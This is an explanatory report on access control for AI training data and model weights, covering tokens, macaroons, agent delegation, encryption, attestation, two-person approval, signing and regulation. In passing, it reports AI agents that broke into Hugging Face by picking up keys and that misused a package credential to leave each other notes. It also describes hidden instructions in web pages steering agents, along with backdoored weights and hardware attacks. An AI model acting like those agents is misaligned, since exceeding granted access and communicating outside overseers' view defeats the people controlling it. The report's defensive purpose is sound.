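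Tokens that a service accepts without looking anything up are harder to withdraw. Gu and colleagues found that Hugging Face's access tokens for apps lasted 24 hours and still worked after the app was deleted. The tokens identified the app by name, and Hugging Face let other people reuse names, so an old token could open a new owner's private app. A laboratory that deletes a dataset and later creates another with the same name could have the same problem. It should tie each token to a permanent dataset number that it never reuses.

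### Macaroons: restrictions that the holder can add but not remove

The training job sometimes needs to give part of its access to another program, such as one that checks a sample of D1 for errors. The job could request a narrower token from the identity service. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a kind of bearer token, called a macaroon, that lets the job make the narrower token itself.

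Macaroons use HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can calculate the code without the key, or work backwards from the code to the key. The store has a secret key K and gives each token an identifier, id. The signatures form a chain:

sig₀ = HMAC(K, id)

sigᵢ = HMAC(sigᵢ₋₁, restrictionᵢ)

Birgisson and colleagues work through an example for a store that keeps its data in numbered chunks. They abbreviate the codes:

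| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | HMAC(K, id) | 90…fc |
| Only chunks 100 to 500 | HMAC(90…fc, "chunk ∈ {100..500}") | f5…30 |
| Only reading | HMAC(f5…30, "operation == read") | 0a…9f |

Suppose chunks 100 to 500 contain D1. The training job holds the second token and gives the checking program the third, which consists of the identifier, the two restrictions and the final code, 0a…9f. When the program makes a request, the store recalculates the chain from K and compares the result with 0a…9f. If they match, it tests the request against both restrictions.

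To remove "operation == read", the program would need f5…30, which is not in its token and which it cannot calculate from 0a…9f. It can add a restriction, such as an expiry time of 15:00, by using 0a…9f as the key for the next step. Adding "chunk ∈ {1..1000}" would not give it more access, because a request must satisfy every restriction.

A restriction on a macaroon can also require fresh evidence from another service, for example that the macaroon is not on a list of cancelled tokens. The laboratory can then withdraw it early, but the holder has to contact that service regularly.

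Macaroons are still bearer tokens, so a thief can use one wherever its restrictions allow. Only a service that holds K can verify them, and anybody who steals K can make a token with no restrictions. Birgisson and colleagues concede that macaroons' only real advantages over some older public-key designs are efficiency and ease of adoption. Even adoption has been awkward. Madden's (2024) slides explain how to combine macaroons with existing tokens, but list the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use them.

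### A service that reads for somebody else

Suppose the laboratory runs a data-loading service that has permission to read D1 and D2 and fetches files for any program that requests them. If the coding agent, which may read only D1, requests a file from D2 through the service, the store correctly identifies the service and sends it the file, and the service passes the file to the agent.

This is another confused deputy, like the reporting service that would summarise any file Ana named. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* bases the problem on an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler (a program that translates code) kept usage statistics in a system directory, and administrators had let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging information. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler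 overwrote it.

Hardy traced the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user and the administrators. When the compiler wrote a file, it could not specify which authority it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some programs soon needed more than two. Checking file names didn't work well either, because users sometimes had good reasons to write in the system directory.

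Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. In the laboratory, the loading service would present a token supplied by the caller, perhaps a macaroon, instead of its own. It would then need no permission of its own to read either dataset, and a thief who took it over would get only the tokens that callers were using at the time. Hardy's company sold an operating system built on capabilities, so he had a commercial interest in them, but his diagnosis fits many later systems. AIStore, for example, is such a deputy when it reads a cloud bucket for callers who have not logged in.

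### Delegating to AI agents

An AI agent is a particularly confusable deputy, because a web page or document that it reads can contain instructions. If it has all of its user's permissions, a hidden instruction can use any of them. Its permissions should therefore be the intersection of what its user may do and what the task needs:

R(agent) = R(user) ∩ R(task).

Suppose Ben asks an agent to remove duplicates from D1 and prepare it for training. Ben has ten permissions, five on each dataset. The task's list of permissions consists of listing, reading metadata, reading, overwriting and promoting, all on D1. The agent gets the first four. It can't promote D1, because Ben can't, and it can't access D2 or delete D1, because the task doesn't require either. It could still ruin D1 by overwriting it badly.

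The formula gives an odd result for Ana. Her coding agent may read D1 but she may not, so the intersection is empty. The laboratory could let her read D1, which is only web text, or keep a separate list of what she may delegate, since she already starts jobs that read data she can't open herself.

#### Naming both the user and the agent

The log should record both Ben and the agent. If the agent uses Ben's token, investigators can't distinguish its mistakes from his. If it uses only its own token, they can't tell who asked for the work.

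OAuth is a widely used standard that lets people give an application limited access without sharing their password. An extension by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, defines how a program trades one token for another, either to impersonate a user or to act as the user's delegate. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, describes delegation. The agent presents its own credential and Ben's token to the authorisation server, which returns a new token that identifies Ben in one field and the agent in another. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends delegation instead of impersonation, which it says is common among agents now.

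*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes another token that the user signs. The token lists what the agent may do and when the permission expires, and can include an address for checking whether the user has withdrawn permission. Ben's signature would be evidence that he knowingly gave the agent those permissions, though he might have signed without reading them.

#### Agents that delegate to other agents

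Delegation gets harder when Ben's agent hands part of the work to a second agent, which uses a third. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that OAuth was not designed to handle such chains efficiently. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that a token can list earlier agents, but different companies' systems share no rules for preserving and checking the list. They propose six formats, which differ partly in how much of the chain they reveal. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) found no consistent way even to describe what kind of party is acting.

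If Ana and Ben both delegate work to the same agent and Ana withdraws her permission, the agent should lose the access she granted and keep the access Ben granted. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that treats delegations as links in a network. If one link is removed, a shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent path to it remains valid.

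An agent can also acquire access while it works. Suppose Ben's agent is allowed to start a helper program and receives the helper's key, but nobody has decided whether the agent may use that key. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) proposes making that decision separately at this point. The agents inside Hugging Face gained most of their access by picking up keys as they worked. This check would help only if such agents could not bypass it.

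#### What is in use

Much of this was still at the proposal stage in 2026. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of AWS and OpenAI among others, proposed combining OAuth with the IETF's workload identity design instead of inventing a new protocol. It was an informational draft due to expire on 1 October. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to tools, uses OAuth, but *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that MCP and a similar protocol for communication between agents standardise only coarse permissions.

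Many tools may still rely on static keys. IAMDevBox, a blog, cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static keys and 8.5% used OAuth. These figures are second-hand and don't measure how many people use each server.

Glean's *Set up GCP Storage service credential*, which is vendor documentation, describes an agent product that creates a short-lived storage token for each request. The agent cannot exceed the permissions of a particular service account. If that account can read more than the person asking, the laboratory needs another check to stop the agent from reading data for someone who lacks access to it, a problem known as a confused deputy.

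### Finding permissions that nobody uses

Even a well-designed set of permissions tends to grow. An engineer gives the training job permission to overwrite checkpoints for one night and forgets to revoke it, or Ben changes jobs and keeps his old role in case his successor needs help. If the laboratory adds two exceptions a month and removes none, after three years it will have 72 exceptions, more than the 52 permissions in the original table.

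A laboratory can use the store's log to find many unused permissions. It takes the permissions granted to each principal and subtracts those that appear in the log over some period. This works only if each principal has its own identity and the log covers reads as well as writes.

The logs used to identify unused permissions have to cover a period long enough to include rare events. For example, the training job reads checkpoints mainly after a crash. If it needs that permission at random times, on average once every 90 days, the chance that 90 days of logs contain no use of it is e⁻¹, or about 37%. A laboratory that removed every permission unused for 90 days would therefore quite often prevent the job from restarting from a checkpoint. With a year of logs, the chance of finding no use falls to about 2%.

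A permission that appears in the log may still be unnecessary. At OpenAI, the log would have shown frequent use of the package credential's write permission from May 2026, because agents were using it to leave each other notes. Someone who knows what the job is for has to compare the logged permissions with what the job requires.

It is safer to block a doubtful permission for a few weeks before deleting it. On AWS, an administrator can do this with an explicit denial and lift it quickly if something important fails. The laboratory should also give every new exception an expiry date, so that keeping it requires a decision.

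### Emergency access

Narrow permissions will sometimes block someone with a legitimate need. If a training run fails overnight and the engineer on duty lacks permission to repair a damaged checkpoint, she will want broader access immediately. Without a procedure for granting it, people tend to keep a powerful credential stored for emergencies, where a thief can find it.

The laboratory can instead let her request permission to overwrite one file for one hour. The system records her name and reason, alerts a colleague, and removes the permission after the hour. The next day, somebody else compares the log with her reason and considers whether the ordinary rules need changing. If this happened on twelve nights a year, the permission would be active for 12 of the year's 8,760 hours.

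AWS has a related arrangement for outside companies working in a customer's account. AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access* explains that their access ends automatically after an approved period and the customer can end it sooner. Emergency access by staff needs both features, because a thief who requested it through an engineer's account could do a lot of harm in an hour.

The procedure must also work when the identity service has failed, which usually means keeping one powerful credential outside it. The laboratory should store that credential offline, test it occasionally, replace it after each use and send an alert whenever anyone uses it. On AWS, it should not be a temporary credential created from the account's root user. AWS advises against creating these because administrators cannot change their permissions afterwards, so a stolen one would keep its full access until it expired.

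## Encryption keys, second approvals and protected versions

Every permission in the laboratory's table depends on the store to enforce it. A badly written rule or a thief in control of the policy service can expose the release weights (W), and an administrator of the store's machines may be able to copy the files directly from the disks. The laboratory therefore needs protections that still work when the store's enforcement fails.

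### Envelope encryption

RAND recommends encrypting weights in storage and on the network. Encrypted weights are useless without the key, so the key needs protection too. A thief could take both if the laboratory kept them in the same store.

Envelope encryption uses two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key in a separate service encrypts the data key. In Amazon's key service, according to AWS, master keys never leave special hardware modules unencrypted, so a program has to call the service whenever it needs one. AWS's *Generate data keys* describes how a program obtains a data key. For W, the whole sequence would be:

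1. The release service asks the key service for a data key.
2. The key service returns the data key in two forms, one readable and one encrypted with the master key.
3. The release service encrypts W with the readable data key, then erases that key from its memory.
4. It uploads the encrypted weights to the store, with the encrypted data key beside them.
5. When the inference server needs W, it asks the store for both. The store checks whether the server may read them.
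6. The server sends the encrypted data key to the key service, which checks whether the server may use the master key. If so, it returns the readable data key, and the server decrypts W.

A principal can therefore read W only with permission from both systems:

R(principal) = R(store) ∩ R(key service).

If somebody mistakenly opens W to all eleven principals, the other ten will download 810 gigabytes of gibberish.

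The key service handles only the data key, which is a few dozen bytes long, so it does not slow down the transfer of the weights. Replacing a master key also takes little work, because the laboratory has to re-encrypt only the data keys. However, a new master key does not stop a thief who has already copied an unencrypted data key. The laboratory would have to re-encrypt the weights with a new data key, and even that does not help if the thief already has a copy of the old file.

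Many stores can encrypt files automatically with keys they manage themselves. This protects the contents of a stolen disk, but the store decrypts the files for anyone with permission to read them, so users don't need a second permission to use the key.

*CryptoTensors* (2025) proposes a file format for model weights with this kind of encryption built in. The design assumes that a thief has the entire file but no keys, and that the key service is trustworthy. The paper does not cover how to protect the key service, so a laboratory that adopted the format would have to do that itself.

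### Keeping the two systems independent

Suppose the store and the key service each have a 5% chance of compromise in a year (an illustrative figure). If the two are independent, the chance of losing both is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

Now suppose that one identity system decides who administers both, and that it also has a 5% chance of compromise. A thief who controls it can open both at once, so the chance becomes

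0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.052, or about 5%.

The laboratory should give the key service its own administrators and login system, and the policy service should have no power over it. Without this separation, having both systems check every request brings almost no benefit, even though the weights are still encrypted.

The calculation covers only failures of the two systems. The inference server legitimately has both permissions, so anyone who takes over the server can read W, no matter how independent the two systems are.

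Encryption also creates a new risk, because an intruder who deletes the master key makes every copy of W that depends on it unreadable, including the backups. Deleting a master key should therefore require a waiting period and a second person's agreement.

### Releasing a key only to approved software

Someone who has stolen the inference server's credential could use a different machine to request the data key. Attested key release prevents this by also requiring proof of what software the requesting machine is running.

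The proof comes from a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes a version that protects a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). When the virtual machine starts, a security processor on the chip calculates a hash, called a measurement, of the virtual machine's initial software. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, using a key derived from secrets that AMD set when it made the chip. Anyone can check the signature against AMD's certificates.

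Microsoft's cloud can release keys on the basis of an attestation report. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* explains that an attestation service turns the report into a list of claims, which the key service compares with a policy attached to the key. The caller also needs ordinary permission. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* adds that the claims must include a public key belonging to the protected environment. The key service encrypts the released key with that public key, so only that environment can decrypt it.

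The sample policy in Microsoft's documentation requires a virtual machine with AMD's protection that meets Azure's baseline, but it does not restrict which program runs on that machine. If the laboratory copied this policy unchanged, a thief with the server's credential could run their own program on the same kind of machine and get the key. The policy should also require a measurement matching the approved inference software.

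Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. Su writes in *Now in General Availability*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, that Azure was the first cloud provider to offer it with NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the speed of the same jobs with the protection on and off, using a newer server with eight B200 GPUs. Inference ran about 1–3% slower with well-configured software, and 30–40% slower with some standard configurations. Training on all eight GPUs ran 10–13% slower, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data during training and the hardware has to encrypt it. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in low figures, and they did not test whether the protection is secure.

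#### What attestation cannot prove

A measurement identifies software but does not show that it is safe. Asad and colleagues note that the hardware correctly reports the measurement of a backdoored program, and that the verifier must know which measurements to trust. If Ana writes an inference program that sends W to an outside address, and somebody adds its measurement to the policy, the key service will release the key to her program.

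*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft of defences against the most capable state attackers. It reports that current AI processors cannot stop a program from leaking data by combining several individually permitted operations. It also reports that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends on the main processor's protected environment, so a weakness there could expose the GPUs as well.

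Researchers have repeatedly found such weaknesses. In 2025, they demonstrated practical attacks that require physical access to a machine, which manufacturers exclude from the threats their products defend against. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports another attack from September 2026, which requires control of the server's software, brief physical access and a device costing under $200. The researchers could forge attestation on Intel's system and said that a simple software patch was not feasible.

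An attacker does not always need physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw, disclosed in April 2026, that let a malicious cloud operator read protected memory and forge attestation reports using only software. AMD has published firmware updates. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that researchers showed in July that a client can verify a genuine machine and still send its data to a compromised one. Microsoft's method should reduce that risk because it encrypts the released key for the machine that produced the report, but it would not help if the report were forged.

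Attested release still helps against a remote thief with a stolen credential, who would also have to forge an attestation report or get malicious software approved. It protects much less against the company that owns the machines, because its staff can physically open them.

### Approval by a second person

Operations such as reading raw weights, promoting a checkpoint and changing the permission rules are rare and serious enough to require two people. Thiergart and colleagues want two authorised people to approve operations on the most sensitive weights and on the keys that protect them. They consider this especially important because private companies have limited means of vetting their employees.

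A rule requiring two approvals can be enforced by a program that waits for both before it proceeds, although somebody who can alter the program can skip the wait. Another way is to split a key so that neither person holds all of it. A real key might have 256 bits, but a four-bit key such as 1011 shows the method. A program picks a random share, such as 0110, and compares it with the key bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The result, 1101, is the other share. Comparing the two shares in the same way recovers the key. Someone who has only 0110 learns nothing about the key, because all 16 possible keys remain equally likely.

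If a key is split into two shares, losing either share means losing the key, and whoever combines them has the whole key for a short time. The shares should therefore be combined only inside the key service's hardware.

#### What the approver needs to see

Ruth needs more than "Ana requests access to checkpoint 412" to make a decision. To approve reading raw weights, she needs to know the checkpoint's hash, which program will read it, where the results will go, when the access will end, and why answers from a running model would not be enough. To approve a promotion, she needs the test results for that exact hash, a list of the datasets and code used to produce the checkpoint, and a list of any tests that failed or that nobody ran.

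The text of a rule is a poor guide to what it permits, so anyone approving a policy change should see which access requests would get a different answer. Cedar can compare the old and new rules and give an example of such a request. For instance, it could show that a seemingly harmless change described as "tidy up project labels" would let the coding agent read W.

The approval should apply only to the hashes that Ruth saw. Otherwise Ana could get one program approved and then run another. Ana should not be able to approve her own request or choose who approves it, and she and her coding agent should count as one person.

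#### When approval becomes routine

Suppose Ruth has to review 200 requests a day, and each takes two minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take six hours and 40 minutes, and she has other duties. She will probably start approving requests after a glance, and a thief's request will look like the others.

This changes the earlier calculation considerably. If a thief has a 5% chance of compromising the requester's account and Ruth misses 5% of bad requests, the thief succeeds 0.25% of the time. If she misses 90% of them, the thief succeeds 4.5% of the time, only slightly less than the 5% without an approver.

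The best way to keep the second approver from approving requests unread is to send her fewer of them. The laboratory can also test the procedure by occasionally submitting a request that she should refuse, because a long record of approvals with no refusals could mean either that every request was sound or that nobody was reading them.

NIST's guidance, which Thiergart and colleagues quote, suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also warns organisations to consider the risks of requiring two people when safety depends on an immediate response. The laboratory should therefore always let one person stop a job or cancel a credential, though restarting the job can wait for a second person's approval.

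#### Approving code instead of each run

For automated jobs such as training and inference, people can approve the program once, and the program can then run many times.

Thiergart and colleagues apply this to "weight enclaves", isolated networks for machines that directly handle the most sensitive models. Only software that has passed testing and carries a valid signature may run there. Researchers cannot type commands on those machines. They develop and try out code on the wider network, where it has no direct access to the weights. The draft also calls for a physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave, in case the other protections fail.

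At the example laboratory, Ana would write a training program and a colleague would review it. The key service would then release the keys only to machines running the reviewed version. Ana chooses the code for a job that can read D2, which is a problem the access table could not solve, and this review reduces it. But the approval also has to cover the settings. If a settings file determines where the program sends its output, Ana could redirect the output without changing the approved program.

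This slows research. An interpretability researcher may change her code 20 times in an afternoon and would need 20 reviews to run every version on W. Doing the early work on a smaller model avoids most of these reviews.

### Running a model without reading its weights

Most people who work with a model need its outputs, not its weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that many people have access to a large model's weights because many teams contribute to it. It recommends least privilege, ending each person's access when they no longer need it, and having a dedicated team look for access to remove. For outsiders who need only a model's outputs, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends a programming interface. It notes that weights can leak after a developer shares them with a small group,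 such as researchers at other institutions.

An inference service provides such an interface. Its users need permission to run the model, but they don't need a decryption key or permission to read the store.

The laboratory's evaluation job could work this way too. In the current table it reads checkpoints directly, and its code changes whenever somebody invents a new test. The laboratory could instead load each checkpoint into a separate inference server and have the evaluation job send questions to that server, so a faulty or malicious test could get only answers, not the checkpoint. The server would still need to read C, but its code would change much less often, so reviewing it carefully would be practical.

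The service has to return enough information for the work, and some tests need the probability that the model gives each possible next word as well as the finished answer. Like activations, these probabilities reveal something about the weights. Thiergart and colleagues treat even ordinary outputs as sensitive, because a competitor could train an imitation model on a large collection of them. The laboratory should therefore log each user's requests and limit their number.

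### Signing models and recording hashes

Keeping a model secret does not stop someone from altering it. Modern encryption can detect changes made by anyone without the data key, but the inference server has that key and could create an altered file that decrypts without error.

Anyone with the public key can check a digital signature, but only the holder of the matching private key can create one. OpenSSF Model Signing applies this to AI models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that the signer lists every file in the model with its hash and signs the list. The list can include weights, settings and datasets. To check a model, a program verifies the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announces version 1.0 of a tool that signs or checks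 a model with one command.

CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, explains in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) why one signature should cover the whole set of files. If each file had its own signature, the files could get out of sync and users would have more checks to perform. Listing a hash for each file also lets several processors work at once. At a gigabyte a second each, eight processors would hash Llama 3 405B's weights in less than two minutes, compared with 13 and a half minutes for one.

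CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its publication. It recommends checking the signature as late as possible, ideally just before a program loads the model into memory. The inference server should get the public key from somewhere other than the store that holds W. Otherwise an intruder could replace the weights, the signature and the public key together, and the check would still succeed.

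A valid signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is sound. If Ruth's review missed 250 poisoned documents, the release service would sign the backdoored weights like any others. According to CoSAI, a signature also does not prove a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A signer can attach claims about these, such as a test score, but the signature proves only who made the claim. An old release with a known fault also keeps its valid signature, so the inference server needs a record of which version is current.

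#### Hashes for every checkpoint

For checkpoints, the laboratory can record a hash at each save. The training job already has to report these so that a restarted run loads the right file. Linking the records makes them harder to falsify:

recordᵢ = hash(recordᵢ₋₁, checkpointᵢ).

Each record depends on all the earlier ones, so if an intruder alters checkpoint 3,000 and its record, every later record will be wrong. The intruder could recalculate them all, so the laboratory should regularly copy the latest record to a system with different administrators. With a common type of hash, that record is 32 bytes long, and it is enough to detect a change to any of the nearly 7,800 checkpoints in a run like Llama 3 405B's.

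### Keeping old versions

Signatures and hashes detect a change but cannot reverse it. For that, the laboratory needs an undamaged copy.

Many object stores can retain old versions of a file. If somebody overwrites a weights file, the store saves the new contents as another version and keeps the previous one. Deleting the file only hides it. The owner could therefore recover within minutes from an ordinary mistake or from ransomware that overwrites files. But an intruder with permission to delete old versions can remove those too.

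A write-once lock prevents this until a set date. The store blocks attempts to alter or delete a locked version, and under the strictest settings even its administrators can't shorten the lock. Someone who controls the physical disks could still destroy them, so the laboratory should keep another copy of W elsewhere, under different administrators.

The lock has to last longer than the time the laboratory is likely to need to notice a problem. If the laboratory saves a checkpoint every ten minutes, locking each one for 30 days would mean keeping 4,320 of them, or about 3.5 petabytes for a model the size of Llama 3 405B. Locking only one an hour would reduce this to about 580 terabytes, but the laboratory could lose up to an hour of training if it had to restore from one.

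| Protection | Detects a change | Undoes a change | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model | Yes, when somebody checks | No | A stolen signing key, or approval of a bad model |
| Recorded hashes | Yes, when somebody compares them | No | Control of both the files and the records |
| Retained versions | Only if somebody compares versions | Yes | Permission to delete old versions |
| Write-once lock | No, but it blocks changes to the locked version | Yes, from the locked copy | Late discovery, or loss of the disks or the master key |

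These protections work best together. If the inference server finds a bad signature on W, Ben needs the recorded hashes to identify the last good version and a lock to ensure that version still exists.

Locks, like frozen datasets, make it harder to delete patient records. The laboratory can reduce this problem by using a separate master key for D2. If the hospital group ends its licence, the laboratory can destroy that key and make every locked copy of D2 unreadable at once. This doesn't help with a request to remove one patient's records unless each patient's records have their own key.

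### Decrypted weights in memory

A processor has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. The store and the key service authorise access before the inference server loads the weights, and neither controls what the server's program does afterwards.

*CloakLM* (2026) describes the security of weights in AI processors' memory as "largely unaddressed", and proposes scattering the weights within that memory so that a raw copy would be harder to use. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out that trusted execution environments protect a model only while it stays inside them. They propose removing a small set of essential weights and storing it separately as a key. Without this key, an image classifier with 100 categories was right only 1.02% of the time, about as often as guessing. They tested the method on image and text models far smaller than today's largest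 language models. An authorised server still has to restore the missing weights before it can run the model, so a thief who controls that server can copy the complete set.

As with a training job's local copies, withdrawing the server's permissions affects only its future requests. The server can keep running the model from memory until somebody shuts it down.

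## What developers disclose, what rules require and what it costs

Outsiders can't inspect a developer's permission rules, so they have to rely on published frameworks, developers' own reports and a few legal duties. Most of these sources deal much more with weights than with training data.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the usual reference point, and is based partly on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 attack routes in its summary of the same name. The routes range from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Permissions block only some of them, and a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine can defeat an otherwise thorough defence.

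RAND sorts defences into five levels, according to the attackers they should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who may access the weights | Through which interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Relevant groups of employees | Ordinary access control, with a log |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Relevant employees, which can mean the whole development team | The internal network, with a hardware security key; weights stay on servers |
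| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | At most 100 people through output-limited access, 50 on an isolated network and 20 who can make copies | Only interfaces that make copying hard |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | As level 3, with continuing checks on the reliability of staff who have direct access | Simple, special-purpose hardware on every outside connection |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody alone | A completely isolated network, or devices that run and fine-tune the model but cannot output its weights |

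At Level 3, even authorised staff can no longer read the weights freely. RAND offers researchers three substitutes. The first is a set of functions that the security team has checked, such as one that takes in text and returns text. The check has to be thorough, because someone could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a seemingly harmless function that returns a single weight. The second lets researchers run any code on the weights but strictly limits the output. The third is a computer with no network connection, in a room where storage devices are not allowed. RAND acknowledges that many existing tools for debugging and interpretability research meet none of these conditions because they need full access to the weights.

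Output limits are hard to set, and two that RAND suggests can conflict. RAND suggests keeping total output per year below about 1% of the size of the weights, but also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each of perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 accounts used their full quotas, they would output 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60% of the size of a one-terabyte model. Meeting the 1% target for that model would limit each account to about 17 megabytes a month.

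RAND also advises assuming that a thief will keep only four bits of each weight, since a model compressed this way still works fairly well. At that size, Llama 3 405B takes up about 203 gigabytes. A researcher exporting a gigabyte a month would need 17 years to copy it, but an intruder controlling 50 such accounts would need about four months. The gigabyte a day allowed to the interpretability researcher at the example laboratory looks too generous, because she could export such a copy in less than seven months.

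RAND's experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more about higher levels. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. They also disagreed about output limits, which some considered very useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The caps of 100, 50 and 20 are therefore informed judgements, and RAND presents its levels as a rough benchmark, not a standard.

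The framework covers only the theft of weights. It deliberately leaves out training data security and protection against altered weights, so its higher levels do not specify who may edit a dataset or whether a training job may overwrite old checkpoints. Parts of it are also out of date. In mid-2024, RAND thought that hardware protection for weights in use was promising but not ready for production on graphics processors, and cloud providers have since begun to sell it. RAND also thought level 5 was impossible to achieve at the time.

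#### Later additions

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend the levels to the techniques and know-how behind better models. They list 44 attack routes and discuss the form of access rules in more detail. Level 2 requires access to be based on roles. Level 3 adds attributes and grants powerful permissions only for as long as someone needs them. Level 4 requires two people for access to the most sensitive material.

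They also warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access may reveal restricted information to employees who could not open the files themselves. A developer could write careful access rules for people and lose much of their benefit by letting one AI tool read everything.

RAND's guidance on the AI lifecycle sets baseline controls for every system and adds others at each phase of development. It is broader than the 2024 framework, and its design phase covers securing data as well as algorithms, people and computing. Unlike the 2024 framework, its list of controls for weights sets no limit on the number of people with access. Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026) describe their *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* as practical help that does not replace compliance frameworks or legal advice.

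### What developers say about themselves

A company's report that it has restricted access is stronger evidence than a promise to do so, and an outside check would be stronger still. The three largest American developers have published many promises and some reports of what they have done, but very little about individual permissions that an outsider has verified.

Anthropic has given some of the most specific public detail. In May 2025, it said it had applied its "AI Safety Level 3" protections to Claude Opus 4, using more than 100 security controls. These included two-person approval for access to weights, limits on how fast data could leave the secure computing environment, and restrictions on the software that employees' devices could run. The standard was meant mainly to protect against criminals and other non-state attackers. It explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders from its scope,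 whereas RAND's level 3 includes insider threats. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, so the announcement is evidence only of what it did in 2025.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its security recommendations for future models on their capabilities. The 2025 versions used RAND's security levels as a guide and recommended higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research than for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Neither the framework nor the company's published advice on least privilege gives the number of employees or programs that can read the weights of its current models.

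OpenAI published more about its practice after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter controls for OpenAI's most capable models, including restricted network and tool access and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". For its next model, Astra, OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements.

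Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that people or programs hold even when they are not using them. Both changes address weaknesses that the July agents exploited. But OpenAI does not say how many privileges it removed, so the reduction could be small or large. It also does not say who can still read the weights or whether each program now has its own credential.

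OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations on testing Astra's capabilities. Such testing is useful for other reasons, but sending questions to a model does not show who can copy or alter its weights.

An outside audit of permissions can be small and expose no secrets. The auditor could choose credentials at random and query the policy decision point to see what each one permits, without opening any files. If 5% of the credentials were too broad, a sample of 60 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). A sample that size would probably miss a single forgotten unrestricted credential among thousands, so the auditor should also request a full list of every principal that can read or write the release weights.

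### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not specify what permissions this requires. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign and use to show that they comply with the Act, gives more detail.

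Under the Code's security commitments, developers should explicitly authorise only the people and software that need access to unreleased weights, review that access regularly, and limit how many people can reach the weights through interfaces not hardened against copying. Developers may use other measures that achieve the same aims. The Code has less on training data, though its measures against insiders include checking the data for signs of tampering. The AI Act's cybersecurity rules for "high-risk" systems, a separate category based on how people use the system, also address data poisoning.

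California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe cybersecurity practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This requirement does not cover training data unless a developer chooses to include it.

SB 53 leaves it to the developer to decide who is authorised and how narrowly, so what counts as "unauthorized" depends on the developer's own rules. If the example laboratory gave all eleven principals full access to the release weights (W), a lawyer could argue that any of them was authorised to change the file. SB 53 also makes a developer answerable for breaking its own published framework. This gives its promises some force but may discourage precise ones, because a promise of "appropriate access controls"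 is harder to break than a promise of two approvals for every read.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 required "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" to reduce the risk of unauthorised access to frontier models. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's. The Act's cybersecurity duty covers models but not their training data.

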